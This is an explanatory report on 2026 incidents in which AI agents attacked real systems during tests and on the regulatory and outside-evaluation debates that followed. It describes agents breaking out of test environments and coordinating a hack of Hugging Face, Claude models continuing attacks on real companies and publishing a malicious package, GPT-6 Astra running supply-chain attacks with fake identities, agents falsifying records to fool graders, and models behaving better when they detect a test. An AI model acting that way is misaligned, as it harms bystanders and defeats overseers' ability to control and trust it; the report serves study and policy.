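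Officials reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack. Alabama's attorney general called it an "AI lab leak" and said it showed that fears about AI were not just theoretical, according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026). In September, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly devoted its first thematic brief to the attack.

OpenAI accepted the label too, as Infosecurity Magazine's headline *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* shows. Cotra went further on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is her personal view, and it is hard to test because if later agents get better at hiding what they do, people will find fewer incidents whether or not the danger has grown.

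### Claude and the three companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes each incident.

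All three incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The made-up company in the exercise shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude attacked the real company. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

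Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public Python package registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

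In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following the exercise's instructions while mistaken about their environment. That explanation fits most of what happened, but it fits the four Opus 4.7 runs poorly, because the model had identified the company as real and kept attacking it. Anthropic is also somewhat reassured that only its newest model stopped, but it admits that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

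The six runs were only about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed, but the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins. The victims might never have found out if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

### The UK institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before their release. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran hacking exercises and had to stop them when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic had already halted all its own cyber tests on 23 July.

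AISI had run seven models through 122 exercises. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the exercises (8%), 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, which was far lower. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there, as Out-Law News reported. It had also switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models.

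AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. But it didn't attribute everything to its own set-up. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had carried out an attack during the tests, with "alignment failures" in the title. Anthropic had preferred to call similar behaviour by the same model an operational problem.

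### What GPT-6 Astra did in simulation

AISI's next tests avoided the risk to outsiders. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model hacking exercises in which another AI system simulated everything it encountered, including any outside target it tried to attack. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block harmful hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

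A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, against projects unrelated to its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer tests. These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Astra invented fake identities to get its code accepted, and in some runs it argued against security reviews that had correctly found the problem.

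It often asked for permission first. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as permission, even after noting that no human had written the reply. It justified attacks by saying that they would do no harm, that no rule forbade them or that it had no other way to finish the task.

AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely to set off an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not on the list was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). The drop suggests that some of the attacks came from vague rules, but a model that still attacks outsiders in 8% of runs after a plain instruction is not safe to leave unsupervised with an internet connection.

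AISI warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it had spotted the simulation. The results could make Astra look more dangerous than it is if it attacked because it knew that nothing was real, or less dangerous if it behaved better because it suspected a test.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. When it launched Astra, OpenAI described the model as more robust than its predecessor and less likely to break its restrictions. Both results could be right, because a model may obey explicit restrictions better than an older one and still act more freely where the restrictions are vague. It may also be better at finishing attacks that an older model would have started and abandoned.

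### How OpenAI responded

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. "Critical" is a category in the company's own safety framework, and by launch OpenAI had concluded that Astra belonged in it. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

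OpenAI's August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came with a limited pause. It covered work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security controls, and teams could resume once they had the controls in place. Cross also reported that the company had slowed its research. This is closer to a temporary halt to fix a safety problem than to the joint slowdown that Clark and Amodei have in mind.

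The new controls included stricter isolation of models, encryption of saved copies and monitoring of everything agents do, including their written reasoning. OpenAI also barred staff from using a new model until it had passed an alignment test. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that the company planned to train models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels, such as the message board.

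Most of these measures would have been sensible before July. They may have come late partly because of the hurry to release models. One expert said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days.

### Misaligned goals, poor security or flawed tests?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, gave two readings of the Hugging Face attack in the statement accompanying its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The default reading is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The more serious reading is that companies' current training methods can leave agents with goals nobody gave them, and that such agents may deliberately break safety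 rules and hide the evidence. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had been present together in a real system.

Others think the panel paid too much attention to the AI systems and too little to the company. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel presents corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and neglects corporate liability, which has a long record. Recorded Future, a security company, makes a similar argument in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Since the panel's own statement puts the security lapse first, the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. It still matters, because people who see a security failure will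 ask for liability and better security, while people who see misaligned goals will doubt that better security is enough.

A third possibility is that the tests themselves produced the behaviour. In all these cases a developer or an institute had told a model to hack something and had turned its usual safeguards down or off. The circumstances differed in other ways:

| Tests | How agents reached outside systems | What the agents knew |
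|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | They broke out of a closed environment | They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical |
| Anthropic, from April | Through a connection left open by mistake | Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but some realised that their targets were real |
| AISI, July | AISI gave them internet access | AISI hadn't spelled out what was off limits |
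| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | They didn't, because everything was simulated | The first instructions were vague, and Astra may have spotted the simulation |

The testing explanation best fits Anthropic's incidents. A model that is told to attack and falsely assured that nothing around it is real will probably attack something real if it can reach it, whatever its goals are. The ratio from the earlier calculation is close to one for most of those runs, so they should change few minds about alignment. The exceptions are the four runs in which Opus 4.7 realised its mistake and carried on.

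The Hugging Face incident is different because poor security only partly explains it. Poor security explains how the agents got out and why they had days to organise, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack they recognised as wrong. The impossible tasks they were given help to explain this, but people outside laboratories also give agents impossible tasks by accident, and they will expect the agents to report back without breaking into another company.

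However, the agents were only trying to get a passing score. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the marking program, not the people running the test. This is good evidence that agents will cheat, and harm bystanders, to get a better score, but much weaker evidence that they seek power or freedom for its own sake.

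Similar cheating is common. In July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and has asked companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst.

This evidence doesn't establish how bad a later incident could be. The UN panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring either. One of Bengio's three conditions has clearly advanced since July. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Both Astra models broke into the network with their safeguards off, although its designers had reviewed it for security and hadn't planted a way in. A group of agents with that ability, pursuing a passing score as the July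 group did, could do more damage than that group.

### Which incidents did Clark cite?

Clark can't have had these incidents in mind when he asked for a brake pedal on 4 June. OpenAI's agents were already probing Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't disclose the attack until nearly seven weeks later.

Everyone on Clark's panel at the Bangkok meetings in October would have known about the summer's break-ins, but the reports of the panel don't show him citing any of them. AFP mentioned them as background, and Clark discussed AI hacking only in general terms in his lecture the next day.

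Clark came closest in his interview with the IMF's magazine, where he wanted companies to disclose, among other things, how they stop a system from breaking out. The events of July support his case for disclosure better than his case for a brake. OpenAI's publication led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic notified its victims as a result of that search. Neither company cited a law that required these steps.

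## What would common safety standards require?

After the attacks in July, OpenAI wrote its own new security controls and decided when its teams had met them. Anthropic chose the length of its waiting period and can end it at any time. Under a common standard, somebody other than the company would write the rule and judge whether the company had followed it.

### Policies, standards and laws

If a bicycle helmet maker promises to make its helmets strong, that is a company policy, which the company can change next year. A technical standard describes how to check whether a helmet is strong enough. In the American test, a laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head and drops it two metres onto a flat steel anvil, and the head's acceleration must stay below 300 times that of gravity. For years manufacturers could choose among several voluntary standards or ignore them all, but since 1999 it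 has been illegal to make or import a helmet for the American market that fails the test.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have much the same design. In each, the company names a dangerous ability, sets the level at which it would become a serious problem, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level.

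The companies' thresholds differ, though. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for automated AI research at a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI's threshold that year was a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. A model that made every researcher faster but couldn't do the whole job alone might cross only OpenAI's threshold. An outsider would also struggle to apply either definition without knowing how the company's researchers work.

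Each company can also revise its own policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements, on certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained in October 2026 that Anthropic's latest policy had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei's answer, as summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that the company needed the flexibility. He may be right, because a company that writes rules for models nobody has built yet will get some of them wrong. But rivals can't rely on a promise that its maker can rewrite, and in the two-developer game there is no fine for breaking one.

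Amodei wrote in his November essay that no one should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

In September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Shared tests would help Clark's Bangkok proposal, because governments could accept one another's results only if they agreed on the test, but agreeing on a test wouldn't oblige anyone to take it. American leadership would probably speed the work up, since most frontier developers are American, but it would also give China less reason to trust the results.

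### The June framework

Anthropic proposed a legal duty in June in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published with Amodei's essay on AI policy. The essay compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and uses the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, as its example. A model that failed to meet high safety standards would not reach the public, or would have to come off the market.

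The framework applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁵. The developer must also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so a university or a small start-up would be exempt regardless of the size of its models.

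Anthropic lists four risks that developers would have to test for: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish a summary of their findings, an account of how they evaluate catastrophic risk, and regular reports on their overall level of risk. They would have to secure the whole environment in which they develop models, against their own staff as well as outsiders, and test those defences regularly.

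Under the framework, at least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. In the essay, Amodei wants a qualified third party to test the model itself, which is a stronger requirement because a reviewer who only reads a company's results may miss a danger the company never tested for. He would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

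The government could then block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties linked to their global annual revenue, rising with each repeated violation. Linking fines to revenue makes sense for large companies, since a $10 million fine is only 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, while a 1% fine would be $500 million. But a developer that had spent a billion dollars on research and sold nothing would pay no fine for breaking the rules unless the law also set a minimum.

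### From June to November

Amodei's 30 November essay sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine it. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access. The last two principles are a speed limit, meant to keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and a broader rule to pace the whole industry.

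The June framework already included testing and independent review, but no limit on speed. The other large change is that the government could now stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. The July attack is a good argument for this change, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that contributed most to the attack. A regulator with power only over releases might never have had a reason to look at that prototype.

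### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Alder, which is at or near the frontier, is about to train a model called Alder 5. The principles apply only to such companies, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

Before training starts, Alder has to assess whether the model will be aligned, whether staff can monitor it and whether anyone could steal it. Alder does this risk assessment itself and shares sensitive details with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Much of the assessment is a forecast, since the model doesn't exist yet. The duty applies to a "new" frontier model. Developers often carry on training a model they already have, so Alder might avoid the duty by calling the result an update to Alder 4.

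During training, the embedded evaluators check that Alder's precautions are adequate and work as the company describes. Under the pacing principle, training must stop if the model reaches a certain level of capability and Alder hasn't improved its safety and security to match. Somebody will have to test partly trained versions of the model to see whether it has reached a level that requires this, and lawmakers still have to set those levels.

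Alder finishes training on 1 May and wants its own engineers to use the model. Internal use requires another risk assessment and, if Alder 5 has "significantly greater capabilities", starts the waiting period. With a wait of 60 days, Alder can't use the model to improve future models until the end of June. The regulator could lengthen the wait substantially. In Anthropic's 14-day version, staff working on safety and security can use the new model immediately, and a law could allow the same. The law would then need to define which work counts as safety. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, is useful both to safety researchers and to researchers improving future models.

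Alder must also submit the model to government agencies, or to organisations they license, to be tested for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other risks. If the testers find an "unacceptable risk to the public", the government can block the release and order Alder to stop using the model internally. A defined administrative process is supposed to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but the word "unacceptable" gives officials wide discretion. Lifland thinks such disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather have the government make them than the companies.

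Once the model is in use, Alder would have to disclose any serious incidents the model causes. Last summer one of Anthropic's models broke into a company's application during a test and then stopped. The law would have to specify whether that counts as a serious incident. Alder would also remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they have complied with the legislation.

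### What should trigger a duty?

Computing power is the easiest trigger to use. A developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity use. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, after three years a model just under the threshold will match one that used to need eight times as much. Cheaper chips will also bring a growing number of ordinary models over the threshold.

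A test of what the model can do is closer to what a regulator cares about, but the results are less certain. Suppose a standard forbids the release of any model that can complete a simulated attack more than 20% of the time. Testers run the simulation 50 times and the model succeeds six times, or 12%. With so few runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Five hundred runs with the same success rate would narrow the range to between 9% and 15%, which is enough to show that the model meets the standard. But the extra runs take time, and evaluators now sometimes have only five days before a launch.

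Results also depend on how the test is set up. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out full attacks in 52% of runs under vague instructions and 8% under plainer ones. A standard with a 20% limit would have failed the model under the vague instructions and passed it under the plainer ones. The standard therefore has to specify the wording of the instructions, the tools available, the number of attempts and whether a close result counts as a pass. Even then, a test shows only the least that a model can do, because a user with better tools may get more out of it.

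Nobody has done this for frontier AI the way engineers did for helmets. The four risks in the June framework also need very different tests. A laboratory can simulate a company's network and count break-ins, but it can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so it has to rely on partial or substitute tasks.

### How could anyone define a speed limit?

Amodei doesn't want to ban AI from AI research. He points out that Anthropic and others have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. But he thinks a model that builds its own successor without human involvement or understanding would be dangerous and may soon be possible. A law would have to draw a line somewhere between these two extremes.

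The waiting period cleverly avoids part of that problem. Inspectors wouldn't need to sort every use of AI in research into safe and unsafe, because the law would restrict which model could do the work and when. But they would have to decide which models are significantly more capable. Suppose the law counts a gain of 20% on some agreed index as significant. A company that improves its model by 10% at a time would never have to wait, although after ten steps the model would score about 2.6 times as high. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a full wait would prevent this.

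The gap matters because even a rule without loopholes would gain only a modest amount of time. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming that companies apply it to every incremental improvement. He calls this assumption generous.

He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than tie permission to capability thresholds. A regulator would then count chips and the hours they run, and would have less need to judge how dangerous a model is. It would still need to tell research from ordinary business, since the same chips can run experiments and serve customers. Better methods would also let researchers do more within the same limit.

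In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in mid-November that no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. He thought this allowed opponents to attack ideas nobody had proposed, and supporters to promise benefits that wouldn't arrive. The waiting period Amodei proposed twelve days later is at least specific enough to criticise. His broader pacing principle is still open to Leicht's complaint, because it depends on capability thresholds that nobody has agreed and on an equally vague idea of matching progress in safety.

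### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust of moving cars.

AI models can produce the same kind of gap without anyone intending it. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions when they recognised they were in an alignment test. The UK institute warned that something similar might have affected its results for Astra.

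Test results could badly mislead a regulator if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model attacks outside systems in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five. Testers will see attacks in only 2% of runs. If the standard allows 5%, the model passes, even though its real rate is twice the limit. Testers could correct the figure if they knew how often the model had recognised the test, but they would have to infer that from its written reasoning, which may not mention recognising the test.

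More realistic tests would help, as would tools for examining what happens inside a model. But it would still be necessary to watch how the model behaves in ordinary use, just as researchers had to test the Volkswagens on the road. This is a good reason to judge a standard partly by what happens after release. It also means that passing a test is a weak guarantee, and if many countries accepted a single result, as Clark proposes, they would all be relying on it.

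### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill put the June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. The draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were so new.

The 37-page draft bill was unfinished. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the findings section was empty and the penalties were blanks or figures in brackets. The bill would have made the Department of Commerce the regulator and required outside evaluators to assess the most powerful models every 180 days. Its compute threshold was 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and counted later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

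The government's power to stop a model was much narrower than the June framework had suggested. The Department of Commerce would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

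This power probably would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The attack killed nobody, and Amodei thought it did little damage. Even if Commerce had known in June that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face, it would have struggled to show that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent. Yet Amodei treats the attack as a reason to slow the whole industry.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also objects to the draft's instructions to the court. The court would have to decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

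For anyone who wants common standards, the draft's worst omission was a way to set them. Evaluators would register with Commerce and certify themselves. Commerce could not set requirements for their work or decide what counted as a safe model. The developer could pay its evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, has standards and licences for evaluators. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

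### What would happen to state law?

Most of the anger was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation for frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept their laws on subjects such as child safety and privacy, but their legislatures and courts could no longer have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.

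A single national rule would let developers report each incident once, to one agency, and a strong one would protect people in states that have no law of their own. But if the federal law is weak, preemption also stops states from making up for it. Under this draft, neither Commerce nor the states could have strengthened the rules on these matters, so every improvement would have needed another act of Congress. Mowshowitz judged that the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

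In June, Anthropic had sensibly said that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The framework called for standards for evaluators, but the draft provided no way to create them, so it did not meet Anthropic's condition for overriding state law.

Cimino conceded that the preemption wording wasn't precise enough and promised to revise it. He wanted to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage and injury thresholds came from California law but that it was probably time to revisit them. He defended the court hearing as a protection against abuse and compared it to how courts handle urgent chemical and workplace dangers.

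Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects that comparison. He argues that courts can weigh the costs and benefits of an ordinary workplace hazard, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control over AI. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. That seems right for a real emergency, provided a hearing follows within days. Without one, an administration could use this power against a company it disliked.

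Amodei's November principles differ from the draft on nearly all the disputed points:

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | A federal court, at the request of Commerce | The government, through an administrative process |
| Required danger | Imminent harm above fixed thresholds | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Outside testers | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
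| Limits on speed | Left out | A waiting period and capability thresholds |
| State safety laws | Displaced on disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation | Free to go further in most areas |

Clark now says a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, so that states can add stricter rules. The new test of danger is also broader, but much vaguer.

Bullock wasn't satisfied, and wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying reasonable things about legislation but that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei replied on 7 December. He took responsibility for two mistakes, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Anthropic had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and had made the preemption clause too broad. He also said that he hadn't read the draft, because it wasn't a major effort to pass a law, and that his team had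 gone beyond its task, EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports.

This explains why the draft differed so much from his own views, but the draft could still do harm. Congressional offices had asked for the text because they were working on the same issues, and Mowshowitz had already warned that they might treat it as a template. Amodei said that for a serious attempt he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress. He now intends to personally take part in debates over AI legislation, both in Congress and in the states.

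## How would outside scrutiny work?

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company defends its rating of the danger from misaligned models with eight claims it chose itself, including that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic also decides what to redact, and in this edition it changed two of the thresholds it uses to judge its models. The chapter on misalignment includes a review by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model.

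The report is still more candid than it had to be. According to a blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked a gap in one of its filters for eleven months, and it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the company had volunteered, provided it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody can check by reading the report.

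Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything, because some details would help malicious users, and some, such as its computing power, are commercially sensitive. These are good reasons, but a company with something to hide would give the same ones, so someone outside the company has to see the unpublished material.

### Ways of looking inside a company

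| Form of scrutiny | What outsiders see | When | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk report | What the company prints | Every few months | None |
| Testing before release | A nearly finished model | The last days or weeks | None without a law |
| Periodic audit | Agreed records and staff | At fixed intervals | None without a law |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what employees see | Continuously | None at present |
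| Government institute | Models the company shares | Before and after release | None of its own |
| Incident reporting | An account of what went wrong | Afterwards | None |
| Whistleblowing | What one employee knows | At any time | None |

Independence varies as much as access. A company writes its own risk report and incident reports, while a government institute answers to ministers or officials. Institutes also have knowledge that private evaluators lack, and Anthropic values the American and British ones for their expertise in intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. But when an institute tests by agreement with a company, the company can still decide what to share.

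Whistleblowers can speak out without a company's invitation, but they may lose a great deal by doing so. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away equity that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company.

Incident reporting works only if someone notices the incident. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 test runs missed a batch in which Claude also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and that it contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing the files for an outsider exposed the mistake before METR had examined anything.

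### What Anthropic promised, and who has started

In September Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. He wanted them to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Without such evaluators, he argued, nobody could verify a promise to slow down. The companies that signed the White House Accord later that month also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

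METR's team started first. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers and desks. They can use internal tools and systems with nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It has had early discussions with Hugging Face, which has some first-hand experience of what escaped agents can do.

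Outside researchers had already set out what they thought such arrangements needed in an open letter published on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want every frontier company to host several evaluation organisations, give them the same access as its own senior risk staff, and let them speak directly to its board. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report.

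### What the evaluators may publish

Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment with the new access, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

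METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about what the missing evidence means. This requires a lot of trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

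In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra points out that outsiders could then judge the evaluators and spot those who are too friendly to a company, and that rival developers could copy safety methods that work. The difficulty, and Anthropic's reason for the redactions, is that details that help a rival monitor its own models may also help it train them faster, which in a race could make everyone less safe.

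### METR's criticism of the risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for about a year before its staff began working inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had seen unpublished material as well as the report, concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

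That verdict comes from METR's updated review, which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR also published its original review, which it recommends people read (METR, 2026). METR had handled a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same way in March. This is useful because otherwise a company could quietly fix a report's weak points and leave readers thinking the reviewers had found none.

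Anthropic's conclusion could be true even if it was badly supported, and in November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because an early warning is useful only if the company recognises it early.

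The planned revisions to the February report are the closest Anthropic has come to a public reply. In August, Anthropic was noticeably less sure of its low rating for automated research, partly because its best tests were no longer hard enough for its models.

### What more access can reveal

An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model is in a weak position, even if the questions are good. The blogger nostalgebraist gives one reason. A developer runs the same tests on many versions of a model during training and adjusts the training until a version passes. The released model will therefore pass the evaluator's tests whether or not the developer has fixed the underlying fault.

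Suppose a test catches a certain fault 90% of the time. If a developer tests 20 versions that all have the fault, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An outsider who tests only a version that passed will see a pass, while someone with the training records can also see the other 19 attempts.

Experiments also suggest that deeper access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment used a single model with a deliberately planted fault, so real cases may be harder.

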